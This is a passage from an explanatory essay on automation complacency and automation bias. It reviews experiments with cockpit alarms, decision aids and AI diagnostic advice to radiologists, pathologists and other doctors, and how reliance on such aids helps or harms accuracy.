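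Users of an opaque system cannot judge its process, but they may know its purpose, which is usually stated in the manual or the advertising. Knowing the purpose can matter a great deal at the start. In a study by Bonnie Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of trust based on its purpose. But to find out whether a program does what it should, users must rely mostly on its performance.

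Lee and See write that trust can be volatile when it rests on only one kind of information and quite stable when it rests on several. One reason is that people who know how a system works can estimate how it will perform in new conditions, as the tourist could after learning where the guide grew up.

Understanding the process also affects how people respond to mistakes. Operators can learn to work around a consistent fault, and studies have found that a small unpredictable fault damages trust more than a large constant one. Most faults will look unpredictable to users who cannot see the process, so these users will probably trust the system too much before the first visible error and too little after it.

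### Beliefs about machines and about oneself

People also hold general beliefs about computers, such as the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. This is somewhat reasonable, since a calculator is not biased and does not get tired. In *Credibility and Computing Technology*, Tseng and Fogg (1999) call belief based on such general assumptions "presumed credibility".

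The evidence for the heuristic was weaker than its popularity suggested. Tseng and Fogg found that direct tests did not support the claim, made by many researchers, that people were in awe of computers. People rated computers no more credible than human experts, and sometimes less. Lee and See cite a later study in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disregard the automated aids in practice. Tseng and Fogg do report that people find computers more credible when they know little about the subject or have already failed at the task alone, but low self-confidence would explain this equally well.

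The heuristic is more useful for predicting how people react to errors. Someone who expects a machine to be perfect should be especially put off by its first mistake. Lee and See report that such expectations can lead people to abandon an imperfect system. A belief in perfect machines could therefore explain why people do not check a program they have never seen fail, but it does not easily explain why they keep using one that fails often, as drivers did in a study where a navigation aid was wrong up to 30% of the time.

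Language models give people another reason to believe what they read, because they can explain any answer fluently. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, argues that this fluency makes the advice more credible, while users with no procedure for verifying it have little means of judging it. Okumura gave four language models descriptions of correlations that did not establish a cause. Each model declined to infer a cause in at least 91.7% of its answers to academic questions, but in at most 18.3% of its answers when asked for practical advice about the same data. Readers who rely on the models to flag weak evidence would therefore get few warnings when deciding what to do. Okumura did not test readers, so the experiment does not show how many people would be misled.

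Another explanation is that people share responsibility with a machine as they might with a colleague. Members of a group often make less effort when they think someone else is also doing the job. The shopkeeper may likewise see no need to look for mistakes if the program seems to be checking for them already. If this is the cause, we would expect people to check more when they alone must answer for the result.

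An experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, described by Lee and See, gives some reason to doubt that people share responsibility with machines as they do with colleagues. Operators of a simulated plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. How they thought others saw them affected their decisions to delegate only when they believed they were dealing with a person. One interpretation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep the final responsibility when they work with a machine. If so, shared responsibility would explain less about complacency with machines than about idleness among colleagues. It might still matter in an office where the manager has told everyone to follow the software.

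People also tend to overrate how well they understand devices, a tendency that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how each one worked. After trying to explain them, people rated their understanding lower.

After five years of using the tax program, the shopkeeper may feel familiar with how it works and assume that a wrong figure would stand out. Asking the shopkeeper to explain where a figure came from would quickly test that belief. The illusion better explains complacency where a familiar screen makes a complicated system feel simple. It is an unlikely cause among people who admit that they don't know how a program works.

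### When it pays not to check

Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki doubted that a missing check is always a lapse, as most of the explanations so far assume. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the word in accident investigations, quotes their objection that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault. Moray also argued that people who watch a system less may be correctly weighing the effort of watching against the probability of a failure.

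The earlier calculations about the shopkeeper assumed that a proper check would find any error. Real checks miss some, so a fuller rule is that checking pays when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > verification cost

Suppose a wrong return costs £500, and comparing a return with the bank statements takes £2 worth of time and catches 80% of errors. The comparison saves £4 on average (0.01 × 0.8 × £500) if the program is wrong 1% of the time, but only £0.40 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time, so checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 0.5%. The table shows what would happen over 10,000 returns if every user followed this rule.

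| Error rate | Value of one check | Do users check? | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cost of checks and missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £4.00 | Yes | 100 | 80 | 20 | £30,000 |
| 0.4% | £1.60 | No | 40 | 0 | 40 | £20,000 |
| 0.1% | £0.40 | No | 10 | 0 | 10 | £5,000 |

When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.4%, the number of missed errors doubles, because checking is no longer worthwhile and users stop catching any of the errors that remain. They are still better off on average, since what they save by not checking outweighs what they lose through the extra missed errors. But an investigator who examined one of those errors would find a user who had not looked at the bank statements for years, and might well call that user complacent.

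The result depends on who bears the loss and how large it is. If a customer loses the £500, a clerk who skips the check saves £2 worth of time and loses nothing, however often the program is wrong. With £50,000 at stake, the same check would be worth £40 even at an error rate of 0.1%.

The rule also assumes that people know the error rate, which they can learn only by checking. Occasional checks can therefore be worth more than the errors they might catch, because they could also reveal that the program has got worse. Checking one return in 20 would cost an average of 10p per return. But if the error rate suddenly rose to 10%, it would take an average of 250 returns to catch the first mistake. A large accountancy firm might file that many in a week, but the shopkeeper files only one a year.

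A missed failure does not prove that an operator was complacent, because an operator who checks at the best rate can still miss some failures. Suppose the best policy for a busy operator is to look at a gauge once a minute, and a fault shows on it for 20 seconds. The operator will miss two faults out of three despite checking as often as they should. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and then show that the operator checked less often.

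Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, attempted this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the other participants, but they became more efficient over time. If success had made them complacent, their monitoring should have got worse. In this model, the best way to monitor was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule above it depends heavily on the error rate. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on which penalties the researcher includes.

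Investigators rarely do such calculations. Aerossurance notes that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents it examined, going back to 2005. It is hard to tell how much this explains without knowing how often equally complacent workers avoided accidents. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, recommends asking whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. Someone who thinks a program's error rate is 0.1% when it is really 1% needs better information, but someone who knows the real rate and still does not check may need an easier check or to bear more of the loss from errors.

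The rational view has most difficulty explaining why some people look at a display and take nothing in. They have already spent the time looking, so they save little by not noticing what is there. If this is common, the time and effort of checking cannot alone explain why people miss failures.

### How automation removes the practice its supervisor needs

Bainbridge argued that automation can reduce the chance of catching an error, which the rule for when to check treats as fixed. She wrote that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the work as they can and leave people the tasks that the designers do not know how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

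Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with few adjustments, but after a long period of only watching, they may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly, as an inexperienced operator would. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the job then requires more skill than usual.

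Knowledge fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge thought they learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

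Even a skilled supervisor may be unable to check the computer's decisions. If the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, nobody can follow each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should override the computer's. Bainbridge called the supervisor's job an "impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control.

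Losing skill can make it reasonable to skip checks that were once worth doing. If 1% of results are wrong, each error costs £500 and each check costs £2, checking is worthwhile only if it catches more than 40% of errors. In the first year, the shopkeeper's comparison with the bank statements would catch 80%. If five years without practice reduce this to 30%, each check saves only £1.50 on average, and the shopkeeper is right not to bother. Telling the shopkeeper to be more careful would then achieve little, because the shopkeeper lacks the knowledge of tax needed to spot the errors.

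Bainbridge's "final irony" is that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most expensive training. They hardly ever need to intervene, so they get less practice than operators who deal with frequent alarms.

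## Laboratory experiments with alarms, monitors and cockpit aids

Experimenters, unlike accident investigators, can decide when a machine will fail and count how many people notice. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

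After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the varying one. When their only task was to watch the systems, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The attention theory predicts this pattern.

The main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, and some of the people with a steady routine had one that was steadily poor. The results therefore do not establish that reliable machines make people careless. Perhaps people stay aware that a routine can fail when its reliability changes every ten minutes, but get used to a steady one whatever its quality. Bagheri and Jamieson used a model to try to answer a separate question, whether these people watched less than they should have.

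In a realistic air-traffic simulation in 2005, experienced controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end, far fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they worked without it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

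### The same events with and without an aid

People also miss things without automation, so an experiment needs an unaided group to show how many errors the aid causes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published such a comparison in 1999. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her report to NASA on this research. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials, which together lasted just over an hour.

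Half the students had a decision aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right, so the students could check the aid against them.

The aided students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3% for the unaided students. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Even so, the aided students did better overall, as the table shows. Skitka gives no separate figure for the unaided students on the last six events, so the table subtracts their results on the other events from their total.

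| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid prevented about eleven mistakes and caused about six, which is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally serious. But if a mistake on one of the twelve events that the aid got wrong is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on the others (11.18/6.18), the unaided students did better. That might well be the case in a cockpit, since an aid may be most likely to fail in circumstances that its designers did not foresee. The aided students also added hardly anything of their own, since someone who followed the aid without a single slip would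 have scored 88.

Excessive faith in the aid does not seem to explain these results. The aid announced 94% of the events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but the students estimated both figures at about 82%. They believed that it failed about three times as often as it did, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. This fits better with the idea that they failed to check because they were busy with the joystick than with the idea that people fail to check because they think machines are perfect.

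Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44). This correlation is the opposite of what Skitka's text describes, which is that the students who found the aid most reliable were the least prone to error. The correlation doesn't prove that suspicion prevented errors, because students who watched the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

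In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether working with a partner would help by having 144 students do a shorter version of the task, some alone and some in pairs. On average, they missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54% of its wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. However, the co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, so the result may be due more to their workload than to people leaving the checking to each other.

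### The engine fire that was not there

Students who take part in experiments for course credit might not care whether a simulated aircraft crashes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have replaced most of the dials, in *Automation Bias* (1998). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters reminded them that an engine fire would show up on five indicators besides the computer's warning message. In flight, the computer reported a fire that did not exist.

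Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

The pilots' own answers make it hard to defend shutting down an engine after a false alarm as a precaution, although ignoring a real fire could be far worse than flying on with one engine fewer. Aviation Today also describes a separate study in which the equipment seems to have made a large difference to what trained people did. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically.

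Many pilots justified the shutdown by recalling several other indicators that had confirmed the fire, although none of these had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. It is unclear from their reports whether the pilots misread the displays at the time or filled in the evidence later, when asked to explain themselves. Either way, people who say they checked a computer's advice may sincerely believe it and still be mistaken.

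Later experiments suggest that people follow wrong advice for different reasons. Some don't check all the relevant information. Some see that the information contradicts the advice but discount it. Others look at the contradictory information without taking it in, and a pilot who did this would correctly remember having looked.

Mosier describes a later experiment in which pilots who met conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis and checked more of the displays. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and made more wrong diagnoses. She also reports that, in the 1998 study, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots already differed in how accountable they felt, so the finding does not show that making a careless pilot accountable would have the same effect.

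### An error every five and a half minutes

Skitka's comparison is good evidence of cause and effect because both groups faced the same events and only one had the aid. The aid's error rate was also known, which is hardly ever true for real users. To get enough errors to count, though, the experimenters had to make the aid fail much more often than most people would tolerate. It made twelve mistakes in 67 minutes, or about one every five and a half minutes.

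If the aid had instead failed once in 100,000 events, the experimenters would have had to run the whole study about 25 times to see a single failure, because the 40 students who used it faced 4,000 events between them. Many of the failures that matter most in aviation or nuclear power are even rarer. Laboratory experiments can show what people do when an aid fails several times an hour, but not whether they would notice its first failure in ten years.

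Laboratory experiments could exaggerate the problem or understate it. The students had less reason to check than a pilot does, because they had no passengers and faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button. But they also knew that the aid could fail, saw it fail repeatedly, and had only an hour to grow careless, whereas the shopkeeper used the tax program for five years and never saw a mistake.

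The gauges in the experiment were also guaranteed to be right, which made every commission error a clear mistake. Real instruments can fail, and if a gauge and a warning system are each wrong 1% of the time, someone who sees them disagree has no obvious reason to believe the gauge. Experiments in other fields share some of these limits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the error rates from one medical experiment directly to practice, because participants in that experiment responded to a simulated system, not a product that hospitals use.

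### How reliable an aid must be to help

Because experimenters choose how often an aid is wrong, their results can be used to estimate the error rate above which people would do better without it. Compared with working unaided, Skitka's aid raised users' accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events where it was right and lowered it by about 52 points on events where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would stop helping when it was right on fewer than about 80% of events (52/(52 + 13) = 0.8).

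In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon drew on many earlier experiments to estimate that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. This is a little odd, because people could ignore a bad aid and, apart from the distraction, do as well as they would without it. People may lean less on an aid that often fails them, but if those with a 60% reliable aid do worse than people with none, they must still be following it too often or spending too much attention on it. Some experimenters have found that aids below 70% can still help people who also see the raw information and can combine the two.

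An overall accuracy percentage also doesn't show which mistakes the aid makes. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alarm warned them of other aircraft that might come too close. As the alarm became more prone to false alerts, the pilots acted on it less often and their tracking improved, presumably because they had stopped letting it interrupt them. An alarm that misses dangers would do the opposite harm, because its silence would mislead people. Two alarms could therefore both be right 90% of the time, but people would learn to ignore one and to rely on the other instead of looking out of the window.

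### Automating more of the job

Designers can also choose how much of a job to automate. From least to most automated, a tax program might highlight unusual receipts, add up the year's profit, recommend which deductions to claim, or file the return itself. People usually do better with more automation while the program works, but they may cope worse when it fails.

Researchers tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions twice, once by how much of the task was automated and once by how well people did. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

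More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (average tau of +0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance after a breakdown, when people had to take over by hand (−0.34 across nine). People's awareness of what the system was doing also tended to decline with more automation (−0.29), although four of the 11 experiments that measured awareness showed no effect and two showed an improvement. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying about tall trees falling farther.

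Some steps towards more automation seemed to matter more than others. In six of the experiments, one version of the system only helped people understand the situation, while another also chose an action. The correlations in these six were much stronger, at +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. For the tax program, this would put the risky step between adding up the profit and recommending the deductions. This is plausible, because people who have to choose for themselves must keep thinking about the case.

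The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The method also records only the order of the results, not their size, so a slight decline and a complete collapse count equally. The 18 experiments are good evidence that the trade-off exists, but a designer cannot use them to predict its size.

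### When the check itself is difficult

The 1993 experiments suggested that people become complacent mainly when they have several tasks, but *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of later research, found that automation bias also occurred when people had only one. These single tasks typically involved making a diagnosis, and checking the aid's answer was complicated.

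The two findings are compatible if total mental effort is what matters. Seeing whether a needle is in the red takes a moment, so someone with nothing else to do will manage it. Working out whether a computer's diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms can occupy a person fully, even without other tasks. On this view, the shopkeeper could have the whole evening free and still accept a wrong tax bill.

Experiments on electronic prescribing complicate this explanation. People made more errors when the software missed a dangerous prescription or gave a false warning than when they had no software. Wrong decision support raised omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the conditions, and commission error rates were 51.7% to 65.8%. But neither harder cases nor interruptions made the bias worse. Perhaps even the easy cases were hard enough to produce it, or people had already decided not to check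 by the time they found out how hard a case was.

One of these experiments measured participants' checking directly, while most others inferred it from errors. Checking is a closer measure of complacency in the strict sense than the number of wrong answers. In both simple and complex cases, fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when the software was wrong than when they had no software. Participants who spent a smaller share of their time reading the references made more errors.

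How often the bias occurs is less clear, and a single overall rate would mean little. In one aviation experiment, people made omission errors at 55% of the opportunities and no commission errors, whereas two other aviation experiments found commission errors more common. Lyell and Coiera also found that researchers report the bias in very different ways, and that few had tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group. Without such a group, researchers cannot tell how many of the wrong answers the aid caused.

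### People who reject the machine

Participants in the experiments described so far trusted their aids too much, but in other experiments people rejected good advice because it came from a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In several of their studies, participants and a statistical model used the same information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Each participant then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on the model's.

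Some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the right answers before choosing whether to use it. They were less likely to choose the model than participants who had not seen this, even when they had watched it outperform them. They lost money as a result, and seem to have forgiven their own mistakes more easily than the model's.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, people estimated the weight of a person in a photograph, saw a second estimate, and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same second estimate, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved their own estimates further towards it.

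The usual measure in such experiments is the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 70 kg, receives advice of 80 kg and settles on 74 kg, the weight given to the advice is 4/10 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A higher weight for the algorithm shows that people preferred its advice to other people's, but not that they relied on it too much. Someone with a weight of 0.4 may still be relying too little on a very good estimate.

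The two sets of results conflict less than the names "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had seen the model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen their algorithm make mistakes, so they could judge it only by what they expected of algorithms in general. The same person could easily appreciate an algorithm at first and reject it after seeing it get something wrong.

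Errors are also unusually visible in forecasting, because hardly any forecast is exactly right and people who see the outcomes will see even an excellent model miss often. Users of the tax program, by contrast, never see its figure next to the correct one. In Skitka's experiment, a student who did not look at the gauges would not have known that the aid was wrong. Complacency and aversion may therefore depend less on how many errors a system makes than on how many its users see.

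Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to choose between a model's forecasts and a person's, often their own. In Logg and colleagues' weight experiment, the alternative was other people's judgement, and the preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that people's use of automation depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust in it.

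Expertise can make people more or less likely to follow automated advice. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their work, gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Mosier's airline pilots were also experts, and nearly all of them obeyed a false warning. Experts probably rely on whatever they have practised relying on. The forecasters had practised forming their own estimates, whereas pilots learn to act on warnings quickly.

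The type of task may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Skitka's students were busy, so following the aid saved them effort. Someone looking at a single picture who has an opinion about it saves little by giving that opinion up. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which people repeatedly judged whether a signal was present, with an aid that gave its own answer each time and indicated how certain it was. People used the aid so poorly that their results came close to those predicted by the least efficient ways of combining two opinions. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements much more efficiently.

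The aid in that experiment had a sensitivity, or *d′*, of 3, meaning that signals and non-signals were on average three standard deviations apart on the scale used to judge them. If the two are equally common and the observer favours neither answer, a *d′* of 3 gives an accuracy of about 93%. A person with a *d′* of 1 would be right about 69% of the time alone. If that person combined their judgement perfectly with the aid's, and their errors were independent, the combined *d′* would be √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, which gives an accuracy of about 94%.

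Even perfect teamwork would therefore add only about one percentage point to the aid's performance alone, while each unnecessary disagreement would risk rejecting a correct answer, so a person in this position should nearly always defer to the aid. Skitka's students had the opposite problem, because they often did not check an available gauge that was never wrong.

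## Experiments with AI advice in medicine and knowledge work

A cockpit alarm signals one fact, such as a fire in the left engine, and a pilot who doubts it can check the engine's other instruments. AI advice can cover a whole judgement. A language model can give a doctor a patient's probable diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the tests to order next. To check all of this, the doctor would have to redo most of the diagnosis.

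The advice also tends to look the same whether it is right or wrong. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells, which doctors count to diagnose a type of blood cancer. The software might give a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell. If it displays only the more likely answer, the pathologist sees the same label as for a cell with a 99% chance. A chatbot's wrong answers can likewise be worded as confidently as its right ones.

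### Answer, advice, answer again

Many experimenters measure the effect of advice by asking the same question before and after people receive it. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (2023), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The doctors answered questions about risk and treatment, received advice from the language model GPT-4, and then reconsidered their answers. Experimenters often plant errors, as Skitka did, to get enough wrong advice to study.

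This design may understate the influence of advice, since people who have just committed to an answer may want to defend it. Some experimenters therefore give one group advice from the start and compare its results with those of a group that gets none. Others give everyone advice and compare the cases where it was right with the cases where it was wrong.

### Mammograms and experience

The best-known medical experiment is of this last kind. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

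| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestions were right, but it made a large difference when they were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced ones were especially likely to follow suggestions that made an image look more suspicious than it was. This is the more cautious mistake, but it can still put a healthy patient through further tests.

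Nobody in this experiment rated mammograms without suggestions, so the differences in the table combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the images correctly on their own, good advice would account for about 15 points of their 60-point difference and bad advice for about 45.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the percentages again with the AI's figure on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

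The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. One common method needs at least 25%, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of that threshold. They measured automation bias by counting the cases in which an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate with AI assistance when the AI was also wrong. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In 29 other cases, the AI's figure led an expert to correct a mistake.

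By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both can be true because a large improvement may not move an estimate across the laboratory's decision threshold, while a tiny change can. If the true figure is 30%, moving from 60% to 40% cuts the error from 30 points to 10 but leaves the decision the same, whereas moving from 26% to 24% changes it.

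The 7% is hard to interpret as a measure of how easily wrong advice misleads people. It is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, which lowers the figure. But people's estimates vary from one fortnight to the next, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 experts' answers might have changed from right to wrong anyway.

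Anchoring is a broader effect than automation bias. It means that a figure people have seen pulls their own estimate towards it, whether this makes the estimate better or worse. Rosbach and colleagues measured the pull by treating each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

(The full equation also has a constant and an adjustment for each person.) An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would end up at about 29%. This anchoring reduces the expert's error if the true figure is 35%, but counts as automation bias if it is 15%.

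Someone with two independent and equally good estimates does best to average them, so a weight of 0.44 is not in itself a fault. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced experts less, but still influenced them, when it was further from the truth than their own. This shows that the experts could not fully tell good figures from bad ones, but not that they would have done better to ignore the AI, because they had to decide how much weight to give it without knowing the truth.

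For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. The number of right answers they gave up was the same with and without the time limit, at 19 of 280. But under the time limit, the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The mean error in the cases of automation bias also rose, from 19.4 points to 27.8. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but with only 19 such cases in each condition, chance could easily produce a difference in mean error of that size.

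More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as in the mammogram experiment. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), the statistical model put people with more than 15 years' experience about 0.18 lower than people with less than five. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so this estimate is mostly extrapolated from the others. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced people may pass up good advice for the same reason they resist bad advice.

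### Doctors with flawed advice from a chatbot

In 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the chatbot's normal recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the normal advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

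These scores cover all six cases. If the whole effect came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, so the effect on people who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

The course did not make doctors immune to flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether doctors did better with the flawed version than they would have done alone. The flawed version would have raised the score of a doctor who would get 70% alone but lowered the score of one who would get 80%.

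*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that doctors diagnosing rare blood diseases often kept their original diagnosis or changed it for a worse one after seeing a biased model answer. They also tended to rate such answers neutrally or negatively, so many of them seem to have noticed a problem. But keeping a diagnosis after bad advice may be the right response, and counting it together with a change for the worse makes the advice look more harmful than it may have been. The estimate is also extremely imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio running from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

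### When the errors are the model's own

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering a medical question and cites what it finds. They planted no errors in its answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

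On the two-sided measure of reliance, the doctors switched to CORA's right answers in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own right answers in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong. They used CORA's advice selectively, though both figures leave plenty of room for improvement.

CORA gave the right answer in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. In those decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 73.4% alone to 89.6% with CORA. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52.2% to 33.7%.

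The questions CORA got wrong were also harder than average for the doctors, who answered only 52.2% of them correctly when working alone. A person checking a machine can correct only the errors they would not have made themselves. The doctors could therefore have corrected at most 48 of CORA's 92 errors, and they corrected 31.

When CORA contradicted a doctor's right answer, the doctor kept that answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported it, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source did. This suggests that a convincing citation can persuade people to give up a right answer. However, the doctors themselves judged whether the sources gave support, and someone who was already half persuaded may have read them more generously.

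Some experiments found no harm. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing a model's advice. Of the 1,680 pairs of diagnoses, 435 changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. The diseases were rare and the doctors were not allowed to look anything up, so they probably needed a lot of help and started with few right answers that bad advice could change.

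### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

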